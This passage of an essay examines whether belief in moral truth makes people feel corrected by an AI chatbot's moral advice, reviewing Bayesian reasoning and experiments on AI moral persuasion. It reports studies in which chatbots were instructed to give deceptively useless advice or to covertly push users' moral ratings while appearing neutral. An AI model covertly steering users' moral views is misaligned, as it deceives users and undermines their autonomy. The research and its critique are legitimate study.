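In a follow-up, 213 people wrote essays for an exchange that never took place. The difference was smaller but still reliable (4.76 against 4.33), even though the two groups were equally confident in their positions. People can evidently become less inclined to think a question has one right answer without becoming less sure of their own answer.

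This poses a difficulty for Snare, because one would expect people who want to learn to believe that there is a truth to learn. Perhaps participants took "learn from the other person" to mean finding out what the other person thinks, which is possible even if there is no truth about abortion. The experiments don't confirm Goodwin and Darley's suspicion either. Fisher and colleagues changed how people argued and then measured objectivism, so they didn't test whether objectivism makes people argue to win.

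Their results suggest one way objectivism and stubbornness could occur together without objectivism causing the stubbornness. A user who asks the chatbot for advice about the wallet probably wants to learn, while one who wants to prove it wrong is competing with it. The advice-seeker may then be both easier to persuade and less inclined to think that either side is mistaken. If so, the users who change their minds most easily might not be the ones who feel most corrected.

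### How much a contradiction should count

Even an objectivist who is not hostile to dissent may have good reason not to change their mind. This follows from Bayes' rule, the formula for how confident to be in a view after new evidence.

Suppose the user answers 1,000 moral questions, each with two possible answers, and is 90% confident in each of hers. If she judges her own reliability correctly, she gets 900 right and 100 wrong. A source that is right 80% of the time answers the same questions. It contradicts her on 180 of the 900 she got right, because it gets a fifth of them wrong, and on 80 of the 100 she got wrong. She is right on 180 of these 260 questions, so when the source contradicts her, her confidence should fall from 90% to about 69%.

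If she starts at 99%, she is right about 990 of 1,000 questions and wrong about 10. The same source contradicts her on 198 of the 990 and 8 of the 10, so her confidence should fall only to about 96%.

In general, if her confidence is *p* and the source is right with probability *r*, her confidence after a contradiction should be

*p*(1 − *r*) / [*p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*r*].

With a source that is right 80% of the time, this gives the following figures.

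| Confidence before | Confidence after | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 27% | 33 |
| 75% | 43% | 32 |
| 90% | 69% | 21 |
| 99% | 96% | 3 |

When a single source contradicts someone's moral belief, she should conclude that she is probably wrong only if her initial confidence was lower than the source's accuracy. If she started out 99% confident, that would take a source that is more than 99% accurate, or four independent sources that are each right 80% of the time, which together would lower her confidence to 28%. Asking the same chatbot four times wouldn't be enough, because its answers would presumably share the same mistakes.

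A contradiction should also change how reliable she thinks the chatbot is. Suppose the 80% is an average, because she thinks the chatbot is equally likely to be right 95% of the time on such questions or only 65% of the time. After it contradicts a view she holds with 99% confidence, the probability she gives to the 95% figure should fall from 50% to about 14%. Her view about the wallet barely changes, but she now trusts the chatbot considerably less. This could look like stubbornness to an observer, even though she has followed the rule exactly.

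Real users don't calculate like this, and the example assumes that she knows roughly how accurate the chatbot is. She can check what it says about opening hours by going to the museum, but on moral questions her only evidence of its accuracy may be how often it has agreed with views she already held. If the chatbot gives an argument, she can assess that argument without relying on the chatbot's record.

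### Why a subjectivist can ignore the same reply

The calculation also assumes that the chatbot's verdict is evidence about the subject of the user's view. Under simple subjectivism, her view is only about her own attitude to keeping the cash. The chatbot would give the same reply whether or not she disapproves, so its reply isn't evidence about that attitude. If she was 90% sure of her attitude before the reply, she should still be 90% sure afterward.

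On a strict non-cognitivist view, the user has no probability to revise, because moral sentences don't state anything that could be true or false. The AI's reply could still change her attitude, as a sad film might, but she wouldn't have learned that her old view was false.

Other non-objectivists can't ignore the reply so easily. A relativist might take it as evidence about what her community's standards require. Someone who ties moral claims to the attitudes she would have if better informed might take it as evidence about those attitudes. The source's accuracy matters to them much as it does to an objectivist, although they would mean something different by "accurate".

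So belief in moral truth should matter most when people are moderately confident. If an objectivist is 75% confident and trusts the source as in the example, their confidence should fall by 32 points, while a simple subjectivist's should stay the same. At 99% confidence, the gap is only three points, which would be hard to detect in a survey. Yet people tend to be most objectivist about the claims they agree with most strongly, where objectivism should have the least effect on whether they change their minds. Snare could therefore be right about questions on which people have some doubt, even if Goodwin and Darley are right about bank robbery.

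### Belief in moral truth and asking an AI for advice

The closest thing to a direct test comes from research on religion. Zheng, Law and colleagues, in *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (2026), asked why religious Americans seek moral advice from chatbots more often than other Americans do. One explanation they considered was moral objectivism, which is common among religious people. They argue that if moral truth doesn't depend on who states it, the source may matter less, and people could learn the same truth from a machine, a priest or a holy book. An objectivist might therefore accept moral input from an AI more readily, even if she doesn't trust AI more than other people do.

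Zheng and colleagues grant that the source has to be reliable, and this seems to be the main difficulty. We all believe there is a fact about when the museum opens, but we don't ask just anybody. Believing that a question has a factual answer gives someone a reason to care how good the source is. Myers and Everett's participants trusted AI moral advisors less than human ones. Objectivism would make people more open to an AI's moral claims only if they also thought the AI was good at finding moral truth.

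The researchers ran two preregistered studies in the United States, with 348 people in March 2025 and 347 in September. Participants reported how often they sought moral advice from an AI chatbot, from 1 (never) to 7 (once a day or more), and how often they prayed and attended religious services. The researchers averaged the answers about prayer and services into a score for religious behavior. In the first study, participants answered a question about morality on a slider from "entirely relative" to "entirely objective". In the second, they rated on a scale from 1 to 7 whether answers to moral questions are generally objectively right or wrong, or depend on people's opinions and preferences.

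People with more religious behavior sought moral advice from AI more often (correlations of 0.31 and 0.33) and believed more strongly in moral objectivity, but that belief did not detectably explain the link. The table covers three other measures. It shows how much more often people with the same religious behavior sought AI advice for each extra point on a measure, and how much of the link with religion that measure accounts for.

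| Measure | Extra advice-seeking, Study 1 | Extra advice-seeking, Study 2 | Share of religious link, Study 1 | Share of religious link, Study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in moral objectivity | 0.00 | 0.04 | 1% | 4% |
| Seeing AI as a trusted moral authority | 0.55 | 0.71 | 38% | 32% |
| Seeking moral advice from other sources | 1.00 | 0.99 | 81% | 66% |

(The shares overlap, so they add up to more than 100%.)

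The 0.00 is the difference per point on a 100-point slider, so rounding could hide a small effect. The *indirect effect*, which measures how much of the link with religion runs through belief in moral objectivity, avoids that problem. It was 0.00 in the first study (95% confidence interval −0.03 to 0.03) and 0.01 in the second (−0.02 to 0.05). The corresponding figures for perceived AI authority were 0.12 and 0.11.

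In the second study, someone at the objectivist end of the scale would be expected to score only about a quarter of a point higher on advice-seeking than someone at the subjectivist end with the same religious behavior. The corresponding difference between the two ends of the perceived authority scale would be more than four points. However, perceived authority is closely related to advice-seeking itself. People who often ask a chatbot for moral advice would naturally say that it is a trusted authority, and they may have come to think so by using it.

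The strongest predictor of asking chatbots for moral advice was how often people sought it from thirteen other sources, none of them religious or AI. A general habit of seeking advice explains the data much better than belief in moral truth does.

These results count against the idea that believing in moral truth makes people turn to AI for moral advice. They are much weaker evidence about whether it makes people readier to be corrected, because Zheng and colleagues measured how often people sought advice and note that seeking advice isn't the same as following it. The user with the wallet may ask the chatbot every day and reject its answers, or never ask it a moral question and still feel corrected when it gives an answer unprompted.

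The measure of objectivism was also very general. People tend to be objectivists about some moral claims and not others, so one answer about morality as a whole may be a poor predictor of how someone would take a claim about lost cash. Both versions of the question used the word "objective" or "objectively", which most of Bush and Moss's participants did not explain in the sense researchers intend. Religious people did give more objectivist answers, so the measure captured something, but noise would still make a real link with advice-seeking harder to find.

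Opposite effects could also cancel out, because objectivists who doubt their own judgment have a reason to ask for advice, while those who are sure of the truth have little need of it. The published analyses don't separate the two groups because moral confidence wasn't measured. And if objectivism makes people more religious, and religious people ask chatbots more often, controlling for religious behavior would hide this indirect effect. Pölzler and Wright mention one study in which prompting people towards objectivism strengthened their belief in God, though they are unsure how well such studies replicate.

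### When a task seems objective

Older research suggests that people trust machines more with objective questions, but the researchers meant "objective" in another sense. *Let the Machine Decide* (Castelo, Bos and Lehmann, 2019) summarizes six experiments with more than 56,000 participants, carried out before today's chatbots existed. In one, the researchers advertised financial and dating advice from either a human or an algorithm. People clicked on the two financial advertisements about equally often (1.8% for the human and 1.6% for the algorithm). For dating, 2.1% clicked on the human and 0.5% on the algorithm.

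A 2019 study found that people's reliance on an algorithm depends on how the task is described. Participants predicting a stock index relied on an algorithm more when they read that prices depend on numerical indicators than when they read that prices depend on feelings and intuition. This difference disappeared when participants had first read about algorithms that create art and understand emotions. Many people now use chatbots that write poems and offer sympathy, so the description of the task may matter less than it did then.

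Castelo and colleagues define an objective task as one that involves measurable facts, but a moral objectivist needn't think that wrongness can be measured. Someone could be convinced that keeping the cash is wrong whatever anyone thinks, and still think it takes a human to see that. The study's results would apply more easily to someone who thinks moral questions come down to adding up benefits and harms.

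*Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) makes a moral version of the comparison. Of its 302 participants, those who considered using an AI to check compliance with moral standards preferred AI more strongly (46.9) than those who considered using one to make moral decisions (34.5). They were also more likely to mention its lack of ulterior motives (35% against 18%). Perhaps people are more comfortable with an AI when the standard is already settled. If so, the user might accept "keeping the cash would break the rule you said you live by" more readily than "keeping the cash would be wrong". But a standard can be settled without being objectively true, and a relativist can check compliance with her community's standards as strictly as anyone.

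### When the verdict fits the user's politics

People's existing moral views may matter more than their views about moral truth. *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions* (Liu and Moore, 2025) reports three preregistered studies with 804 participants in total. Participants read about an AI that looks for unusual patterns in the decisions of judges and bank managers. In one story, it finds that a loan manager rejects same-sex couples' mortgage applications unusually often, which is likely to concern liberals. In another, it finds that a judge rules against companies in pollution cases far more often than average, which is more likely to concern conservatives. Participants rated whether the person should be investigated, whether they trusted the AI's judgment and whether the AI was being fair.

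In the first two studies, participants were more willing to act on the AI's finding when it fitted their politics, even after controlling for their general attitudes to AI. Trust and perceived fairness also rose with political fit in the second study, but not reliably in the first. The researchers had expected the effect to be stronger among conservatives, but it was stronger among liberals. However, most participants leaned left, so the comparison included relatively few conservatives.

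Liu and Moore explain this as motivated reasoning, in which people judge information by whether it suits what they already believe. Some of the results could also be explained without it. A participant who is glad that the judge rules against polluters may believe the AI completely and see nothing to investigate. And as the Bayesian example shows, it can be reasonable to trust a source less after it contradicts something you were sure of. The AI in these stories reports a statistical pattern that could in principle be checked and doesn't make a moral argument, so the results may understate how much political fit matters when a chatbot says outright that something is morally wrong.

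Users' politics can obscure how objectivism affects their readiness to be corrected. More objectivist users will seem readier to accept correction if the chatbot's moral claim happens to fit their politics, and less ready if it offends their politics. An experiment would therefore need moral claims from both political sides.

Newer research focuses on how well an AI's reasoning fits the user's values. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) examines how people choose between AI advisors that may share their decision, their reasons or both. It also cites earlier evidence that people scrutinize an AI's reasoning less when they agree with its conclusion. It leaves open whether people who believe in moral truth respond differently when an AI disagrees with them.

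### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have measured how objective people think a particular moral claim is, had an AI contradict them about it, and asked whether they felt corrected. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026), which examines AI's influence on moral judgments, probably has the closest design. A direct test would need a few simple additions to it.

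Participants would first rate a list of claims about facts, morals and tastes. For each claim, they would say whether they agree, how confident they are, and whether two people who disagree about it could both be right (the objectivism question). They would also estimate how likely they are to be the one who is wrong in such a disagreement. Some participants would answer the objectivism question only at the end, in case answering it earlier affects their other responses.

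A few days later, each participant would read short messages that disagree with some of their answers. Half would learn that an AI wrote the messages and half that a person did, but the text would be the same. Some messages would only state a verdict and others would also give a reason, since a belief in moral truth may matter more when the message gives no reason. Another group would answer again without reading any messages, which would show how much people's answers drift on their own.

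The experimenters would have to choose claims that people hold with only moderate confidence. Such claims are easy to find for tastes and for facts that people often get wrong. Moral claims about bank robbery would be unsuitable because people's views are so firm that hardly anyone would change their mind, which would repeat the 49-out-of-50 problem. Cases like the wallet, or whether someone may read a partner's messages if she suspects an affair, seem more suitable.

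After each message, participants would give their judgment again and choose the description that fits best:

- I was wrong before, and now I have it right.
- I have changed my mind, but I wasn't wrong before.
- I am less sure than I was.
- My view is the same.

The instructions could include Goodwin and Darley's reminder that the question is about what people privately think, not what they would be willing to say to the other person. A box where people can explain their answers would also help, because by "I was wrong" they might mean only "I see your point."

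The main comparison would be within each person, between moral claims they rate as objective and moral claims they hold with equal confidence but don't rate as objective. This avoids comparing objectivists with non-objectivists, who may also differ in religion and openness.

| Result for moral claims held with equal confidence | Hypothesis it would support |
|---|---|
| People move further on the claims they rate as objective | Belief in moral truth makes people readier to be corrected (Snare) |
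| People move less far on those claims | Belief in moral truth makes people less ready (Goodwin and Darley) |
| People move equally far, but say "I was wrong before" more often about those claims | Objectivism affects how people understand a change, but not whether they change |
| People treat AI and human messages more alike on those claims | Any reliable channel to moral truth will do (Zheng and colleagues) |

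Several of these possibilities could be true together. For example, people might change their views less on claims they consider objective, but be more likely to say they had been wrong when they do change them. If the differences disappeared once researchers controlled for confidence, confidence would be the better explanation, and objectivism might matter very little.

The factual claims and the tastes would show whether the question about being wrong works. People should say "I was wrong before" often when they change their minds about a fact and rarely when they change their minds about a singer. If they said it equally often about both, they would probably be saying it out of politeness. Unless the question passes this test, it would mean little that people describe a changed moral view in the same way as a corrected fact.

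The experiment would still have a weakness, because the experimenters can't assign people a belief in moral truth. They could try to shift that belief by telling people that nearly everyone agrees about the wallet, but that would also make the chatbot's view more credible. They could instead copy the cooperative instructions from the essay study. People given those instructions gave less objectivist answers than people given the competitive ones, but were just as confident. However, the cooperative instructions also tell people to learn from the other side, so the experimenters couldn't tell whether a change of mind came from weaker objectivism or from the instruction to learn.

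## How far AI advice changes moral judgments, and by what route

Suppose the user who wanted to keep the cash thinks, after reading the chatbot's reply, that she should hand it in. She may have deferred to the chatbot, or she may have weighed its reasons and seen for herself why the owner's loss matters. She may also have done neither, since people sometimes change an answer just because they reread the question, or accept any suggestion that spares them an unpleasant choice.

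All of these routes look the same on a rating scale. To tell them apart, researchers have changed who seems to be giving the advice, or removed the reasons given for it, and checked whether the advice still changes people's judgments.

### The first trolley experiment

For *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked ChatGPT several times in December 2022, two weeks after its release, whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. It argued sometimes for the sacrifice and sometimes against. They then showed each of their American participants one of these answers and asked them to judge one of two trolley dilemmas: whether to divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one (the "switch" version), or to stop it by pushing a large stranger off a bridge (the "bridge" version).

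The advice moved judgments in both versions, and in the bridge version it reversed the majority view. It made little difference whether participants thought the advice came from ChatGPT or from a "moral advisor".

Afterwards, 80% of participants said they would have made the same judgment without the advice. But those who had read an argument for the sacrifice were more likely to say they would have favored it anyway than those who had read an argument against it. The researchers had assigned the advice at random, so the two groups should have given similar answers if they were judging themselves accurately. A good number of participants must therefore have been wrong about themselves. Only 67% thought that others would have judged the same without advice.

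The evidence has weaknesses. The analysis kept only 767 of 1,851 participants, because the rest misidentified the advisor or the advice. Some participants may have said they would have made the same judgment without the advice just to seem consistent. Because every answer came with an argument, the experiment can't show whether participants deferred to the advisor or weighed the reasons.

### The same advice from a different advisor

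If people defer to a source because they trust it, the same advice should influence them more when it comes from a source they trust more. Landes and colleagues tested this in the first two of their three studies, using everyday dilemmas. In one dilemma, someone has promised to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds that it would sell for $300 online.

In the first study, 189 people in the United Kingdom read six such dilemmas, each with four sentences of advice to take either the selfish or the generous option. GPT-4o wrote all the advice, but half the participants believed it came from Frederick Shields, a man with a PhD in philosophy. Participants in both groups marked what should be done on a slider from −50 (selfish) to 50 (generous).

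Participants who got selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than those who got generous advice. This gap did not reliably depend on whether the advice was attributed to Shields or ChatGPT. Yet participants rated Shields as more reliable than ChatGPT (57.6 against 51.1 out of 100), and as more trustworthy when the advice was generous.

The study found no clear difference between the two names, but it could have missed one nearly as large as the effect of the advice itself. The best estimate is that the advice worked about 2 points better under one name than the other, with a margin of error of about 11 points either way, based on the published statistics.

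A much larger study, *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026), found a similar split between trust and influence among 6,896 people in 12 countries, so the pattern isn't limited to Britain. Participants generally trusted human advisors more than AI ones, but still tended to move their judgments towards the AI's advice. They did so especially when the advice was deontological, meaning that it appealed to duties or prohibitions rather than to the best overall consequences. This difference suggests that participants were responding partly to the content of the advice, and not only to the fact that an AI had given it.

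The second study by Landes and colleagues, with 490 participants, gave people a reason to distrust the chatbot. Each participant first answered one dilemma, about either the laptop or a used car, and then tried out "AdviceAI" (actually GPT-4o) by asking it about problems of their own choosing. The model had instructions to be useful to half of them and to give the other half advice that only looked useful. Some of that advice was very bad, and one participant who asked about teammates who weren't doing their share was told to try daily interpretive dance sessions.

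AdviceAI then gave all participants a sensible-sounding passage about the original dilemma that recommended either the selfish or the generous option, and they answered again. The table shows the average change in their answers, calculated from the published statistical model.

| AdviceAI's earlier answers | After generous advice | After selfish advice |
|---|---|---|
| Useful | 6 points more generous | 18 points more selfish |
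| Useless | 11 points more generous | 18 points more selfish |

On a scale from −50 to 50, participants rated the useful version's advice at 38 and the useless version's at −33. But the useless version was no less persuasive, and the difference between 6 and 11 points could be due to chance. With the useful version, whether the advice was selfish or generous made a difference of about 24 points.

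These results count against the idea that people track how good a chatbot has been and defer to it accordingly. They don't show whether participants weighed the reasons in the final passage or deferred to it because it sounded competent. After reading that passage, participants raised their rating of the useless version to about zero, so they seem to have been willing to forgive its earlier responses.

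In two studies with 1,925 people in total, Ikeda (2024), *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, found that advice from ChatGPT worked much like advice from an expert, though not on every decision. Trust in AI was unrelated to how far people followed ChatGPT's advice, but people with more "personal fear of invalidity", roughly a fear of making the wrong decision, were more open to advice from both sources. That might reflect a readiness to admit mistakes, but someone who fears being wrong may also follow advice without having concluded that her own answer was mistaken.

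*Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the wallet case because the AI argued against judgments participants had already given. The 130 participants in Japan, 56 young adults and 74 people aged 65 or over, judged both trolley cases. After an experimenter reminded them of their answer, they read aloud a counterargument from ChatGPT. About 32% reversed their judgment in the switch case and 37% in the bridge case.

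Trust in AI again didn't predict who reversed. In both cases, people who had found the judgment difficult were more likely to reverse, and in the switch case, so were people who were less confident in their answer. This fits the Bayesian calculation. But nobody judged the cases twice without reading a counterargument, so we don't know how many would have switched sides anyway. The scale also had no midpoint, so a single step from "somewhat inappropriate" to "somewhat appropriate" counted as a reversal.

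### Advice without reasons

The third study by Landes and colleagues tested more directly whether people respond to reasons. After talking with the useful version of AdviceAI, 663 people received a recommendation to be selfish. One group read the same reasons as in the earlier studies. Another read the recommendation without reasons, followed by a neutral restatement of the dilemma to keep the length similar. The last group read absurd reasons, for example that laptops are known to become sentient and might feel underappreciated if sold for only $200.

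People who got no reasons moved 6.9 points in the selfish direction. The published averages suggest that those who got good reasons moved about 10 points, but this was not reliably further. For both groups together, the average answer fell from 25.3 to 16.9, a fairly large effect by the usual standards (partial eta squared 0.13). People who got absurd reasons moved 6.9 points towards generosity. They also differed clearly from people who got no reasons (partial eta squared 0.09), but Landes and colleagues had not predicted that absurd reasons would backfire and urge caution about that result.

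They conclude that people apply a "seems good enough" test. On this account, a user glances over the advice for obvious flaws and, if she finds none, defers to the chatbot, accepting the recommendation because the chatbot made it.

The account is plausible, but the argument for it has a gap, because people who read a bare recommendation can think of reasons themselves. Almost anyone can see why a person might prefer $300 to $200 without a four-sentence explanation, and the restated dilemma mentioned both prices. If participants supplied the obvious reason themselves, both groups may have been weighing reasons. A better test would use a recommendation whose grounds are hard to guess, so that people given no reasons would have none to weigh.

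The study also had no control group that answered twice without a recommendation. If people become 3 points more generous simply by thinking about the uncle again, the bare recommendation had an effect of about 10 points and the absurd reasons backfired by only 4. All the advice in this study was selfish, so the reasons may just have been weak. A chatbot can give better reasons when it tells the user to return a stranger's rent money.

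Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, showed 1,269 people advice on the bridge version of the trolley problem, either with a short justification or without one. Participants followed the advice no more readily when it came with a justification. This was also true when they thought it came from a human moral advisor, so the indifference to reasons doesn't seem to be specific to AI advice.

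The published version, *Justification optional* (2026), suggests that advice gives people an easy way out of a dilemma. Someone who wants the choice to be over can follow the advice without trusting the chatbot or finding its reasons convincing, so they would be neither deferring in the usual sense nor weighing reasons. This would also explain why the people in Japan who found the judgment difficult were more likely to reverse it. But it is only a suggestion, and it fits the bridge dilemma better than the wallet case, where handing in the wallet is at worst disappointing and the user has much less to escape from.

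### When reasons did matter

*A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 165 people in Russia answered 18 trolley-type dilemmas. Some of them first heard a synthetic voice, which they took to be an AI system, give its own answer. On 12 of the dilemmas, the researchers had scripted answers that went against what most people would say. Participants conformed considerably more when the voice added a sentence or two of ethical reasoning than when it gave only an answer (Cohen's d of 0.80, conventionally a large difference). The voice with reasons had about as much influence as six actors on a video call who all gave the scripted answers.

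This may not contradict the other results. If people accept advice that seems good enough, they should reject an answer that goes against common opinion when it comes without a justification, and a justification might change their minds. They don't need one to accept advice to take the higher offer for a laptop. In interviews, people who had heard answers without justifications called the AI a "soulless machine" or assumed that it hadn't finished its training.

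An effect of giving reasons also does not prove that participants weighed them. The voice repeatedly cited ethical principles, which may have made it sound like an authority. One participant said that it probably had all the moral norms uploaded into it, and another agreed that it knew more about morality than he or she did. If participants followed the voice because they saw it as an authority, the reasons worked by encouraging deference.

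The groups were small, at about 40 people each, and the paper's description of how it measured conformity is confusing. It describes scoring each person's distance from "predicted" answers, derived from a control group that heard no advice, and counting a small distance as conformity. But answering like people who heard no advice would normally suggest independence. The "predicted" answers were presumably the scripted ones, but the unclear description makes it hard to put much weight on the size of the effect.

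Another result from the same experiment is easier to interpret. Participants gave each answer aloud and also wrote it on a private form. Among those who faced the six actors, 56% of the spoken answers differed sharply from the written ones, compared with 2.6% among those who heard the AI give reasons. People apparently went along with the group in public without being persuaded. Venerina and colleagues infer that the AI with reasons really changed people's moral judgments. That may be true, but participants gave both answers within a minute, so the match is only weak evidence that they were convinced.

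### Reasons that people give afterwards

*Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military cadets, shows the difficulty of asking people why they changed their minds. About half the cadets moved towards the utilitarian option after a robot or a human recommended it. When the advisor then recommended protecting civilians instead, most of these cadets moved again, often back to where they had started.

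None of the cadets advised by the robot said that they had blindly followed it. They gave their own reasons, for example that fewer people would die, and several said they didn't trust a computer's morals. They may have weighed each recommendation on its merits and found the second argument better, but a cadet who went along with whatever he heard last could have written the same explanations.

In a dissertation, Wolff found that AI and human moral advice had similar effects, and that people were more likely to revise an earlier decision if they considered the opposing advice helpful. This second finding could mean that useful reasons persuade people, or that being persuaded makes advice seem more useful.

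The laptop study with good, absent and absurd reasons gives a specific reason to be cautious about such reports. Participants who read good reasons were more likely than those who read none to say that AdviceAI's reasons had made them rethink their answer, but their answers had not shifted reliably further. Being given reasons seems to make people feel they have thought about a question, whether or not the reasons change their answer much.

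### A chatbot that pushed in both directions

The experiments above gave people short, fixed pieces of advice as they made their decision. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, instead let people discuss the moral question itself with a chatbot. Their 53 participants, recruited at the University of Hong Kong, rated eight acts from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). The acts included a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly and a teacher hitting a pupil's hand with a ruler for falling asleep.

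After rating an act, each participant had a five-minute conversation with a chatbot and then rated the act again. Four of the eight conversations were about the act. In these, the chatbot had instructions to lower the participant's rating if it was above 5 and raise it if it was below 5. The other four were about neutral topics, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. Forty-seven people rated the acts once more about two weeks later. The table gives average ratings for these 47 people, only 26 of whom had a conversation in which the chatbot pushed for a stricter judgment.

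| Conversation | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot pushed for a stricter judgment (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot pushed for a more lenient judgment (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Neutral topic (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Ratings moved in the direction the chatbot pushed, by more than a point when it pushed up and half a point when it pushed down, and the shifts were still there two weeks later. Further changes during those two weeks were too small to be reliable, although Teng and colleagues write that the effect grew.

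The researchers chose acts that people in a pilot study had judged moderately immoral, with average confidence between 3.6 and 5.5 out of 9, which probably made judgments of them easier to change.

The chatbot always tried to raise low ratings and lower high ones, so some of the movement may have had nothing to do with it. Extreme ratings tend to become less extreme when people answer again, because they were extreme partly by chance. This effect, called *regression to the mean*, hardly shows in the average for the neutral conversations, where rises in low ratings and falls in high ones cancel out.

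Teng and colleagues checked for regression to the mean by splitting the neutral conversations into those that followed a high rating and those that followed a low one. Immediately afterwards, the ratings in neither group had changed reliably, while the ratings that the chatbot had tried to change had moved, so regression doesn't explain the immediate effect. It is harder to rule out two weeks later, because the high ratings in the neutral condition had also fallen. We need to know whether they had fallen less since the first rating than the high ratings the chatbot had tried to change, but the published check compares only the second and third ratings.

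The paper's overall "persuasion index" doesn't settle this either, because it gives the same drift towards the middle a higher score when the conversations are about the acts than when they are about cats and dogs. Suppose a participant's ratings drift from 8 to 7 and from 2 to 3 for no reason. If the conversations were about the acts, both changes count as successful persuasion, and the average index is 0.31. If the conversations were about cats and dogs, the fall counts as negative, and the average is 0.19.

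Alternatively, talking about an act for five minutes may make people more moderate, whichever way the chatbot leans. A person who thinks the teacher did something terrible may soften after considering the circumstances, and a person who saw nothing wrong may start to think about the pupil. To test this, some participants would have to discuss the same acts with a chatbot that wasn't instructed to push them either way.

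If the chatbot did cause the shifts, deference seems a less likely route here than in the other experiments. It was instructed to appear neutral, to raise considerations mostly as questions and comparisons, and never to reveal which way it was pushing. If it complied, participants weighed considerations selected to favor one side, with no stated verdict to defer to.

The shift was also quite narrow. Participants also rated how severely each person should be punished. Two weeks later, the overall punishment index was no higher after conversations about the acts than after neutral ones, and the chatbot's push towards leniency never reliably changed these ratings. We might expect someone who has really come to think an act less wrong to want a milder punishment. Teng and colleagues reply that punishment is a separate kind of judgment and that the chatbot hadn't targeted it. That is fair, but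 the result leaves some doubt about how deep the change went.

### Whether participants noticed

Teng and colleagues say that participants remained unaware of the attempt to influence them. Their evidence is that participants rated the persuading chatbot and the neutral one as similarly likeable and convincing after each conversation.

This is weak support. The researchers didn't ask participants whether the chatbot had been trying to change anyone's mind, and people can find someone likeable and convincing even when they notice he is trying to persuade them. It is also unclear what "convincing" means in a conversation about cats and dogs, so similar scores may reflect two different judgments. The study found no reliable difference, but with 53 participants it could have missed one.

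Some participants may have guessed what the study was about and changed their ratings to oblige the researchers. Participants rated an act, discussed it with the chatbot and immediately rated it again, several times within an hour. Those who had given both high and low ratings would have seen the chatbot find excuses for one person and raise worries about another. The researchers could have checked for this by asking participants at the end what they thought the chatbot was trying to do and whether it had favored one side.

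The first trolley experiment offers better evidence that people miss an AI's influence, because it compared participants' self-reports with the influence implied by random assignment. But people can notice an attempt to persuade them without noticing its effect. A user may recognize that the chatbot's advice is meant to get her to hand in the wallet, and still wrongly think she would have done so anyway.

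### Changed ratings and admitted mistakes

All these experiments measured participants' answers, but none asked whether participants thought their earlier answers had been wrong. When a participant's rating of the teacher falls from 7.5 to 7, she may think she had judged him too harshly, feel less strongly about it that day, or not notice that her rating has changed.

A few remarks in the Russian interviews come closer. One participant had considered an act "categorically wrong" until the AI pointed out that the situation was ambiguous, which sounds more like a loss of certainty than a correction. Another, who had heard only bare answers, wondered whether they had misunderstood the question, but reread it, decided that their own answer was the more moral one and attributed the mistake to the AI. A third had followed the AI's reasoning and still felt that the decision was entirely their own.

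Tamura and colleagues evidently foresaw that participants might take a counterargument as a correction. After the experiment, they told participants that the trolley cases had no correct answers and that the AI had not found their judgment incorrect. But they did not first ask participants whether they had taken the counterargument as a correction.

Participants' comments about AdviceAI give some reason to doubt that many of them would have felt corrected. In the study that varied the reasons, they stated their view before getting the advice, so there was a view for the advice to correct. Yet they largely reported that the advice had not affected their answer. A person who believes that can hardly think the chatbot corrected her, even if her answer changed.

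## Whether feeling corrected makes moral persuasion legitimate

Suppose the user changes her mind about the wallet and feels corrected. If a friend complained that a machine had talked her into a moral view, she might answer that it had only pointed out a mistake. We would accept that answer if the chatbot had correctly told her what the law is. Whether we should also accept it when the claim is "keeping the cash would be wrong" depends on what makes influence *legitimate*. Influence is legitimate here if she has no good reason to complain about how the chatbot changed her mind.

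### An argument from the user's own standards

Spelled out, her answer is an argument like this:

1. She believes that there is a right answer to whether the finder may keep the cash.
2. She wants to believe the right answer, whatever it turns out to be.
3. She takes the chatbot's claim as evidence of what the right answer is.
4. She changes her mind for that reason.
5. Influence that changes someone's mind through her own standards for what to believe is legitimate.
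6. So the chatbot's influence on her was legitimate.

Feeling corrected serves as a sign that premises 1 to 4 are true. Someone who saw the question as a matter of taste, or who gave in because she was tired, would be less likely to feel corrected.

Her belief in a right answer is the easiest premise to grant, but where she got it matters. If she had no view about moral truth until she read "you were mistaken", the chatbot supplied the standard it then appealed to, so it was hardly working through her own standards.

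She may want more than the right answer. She may have been hoping for permission to keep the money. She may also want to work out moral questions for herself, in which case adopting the chatbot's view on its word would violate that standard while satisfying her wish for the right answer.

She may be wrong about whether she took the claim as evidence and changed her mind for that reason. In the experiments on AI advice, many people misjudged what had influenced them. She could sincerely report that she had weighed the evidence when the reply's fluency was the main reason she changed her mind.

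Even if all of this went as she thinks, premise 5 is false as it stands, because someone can respond sensibly to evidence and still be influenced unfairly. Suppose a swindler shows her a forged page of the local law, which requires finders to give lost cash to a "collection officer", and says he is that officer. She believes the legal question has a right answer, wants to know it, takes the page as evidence and changes her mind because of it. She has followed her own standards throughout, but she still has a very strong complaint against him.

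The obvious fix is to require that the source deserve her trust. For a page of law, that means reporting the law honestly and accurately. The requirement is harder to define for a moral claim, because philosophers disagree about whether moral claims report anything. Sayre-McCord (2013), in *Realism, Moral*, defines moral realism as the view that people who make moral judgments purport to report moral facts and that such facts exist. Error theorists and quasi-realists reject realism, and each of the three views requires something different of the chatbot.

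### If there are moral facts

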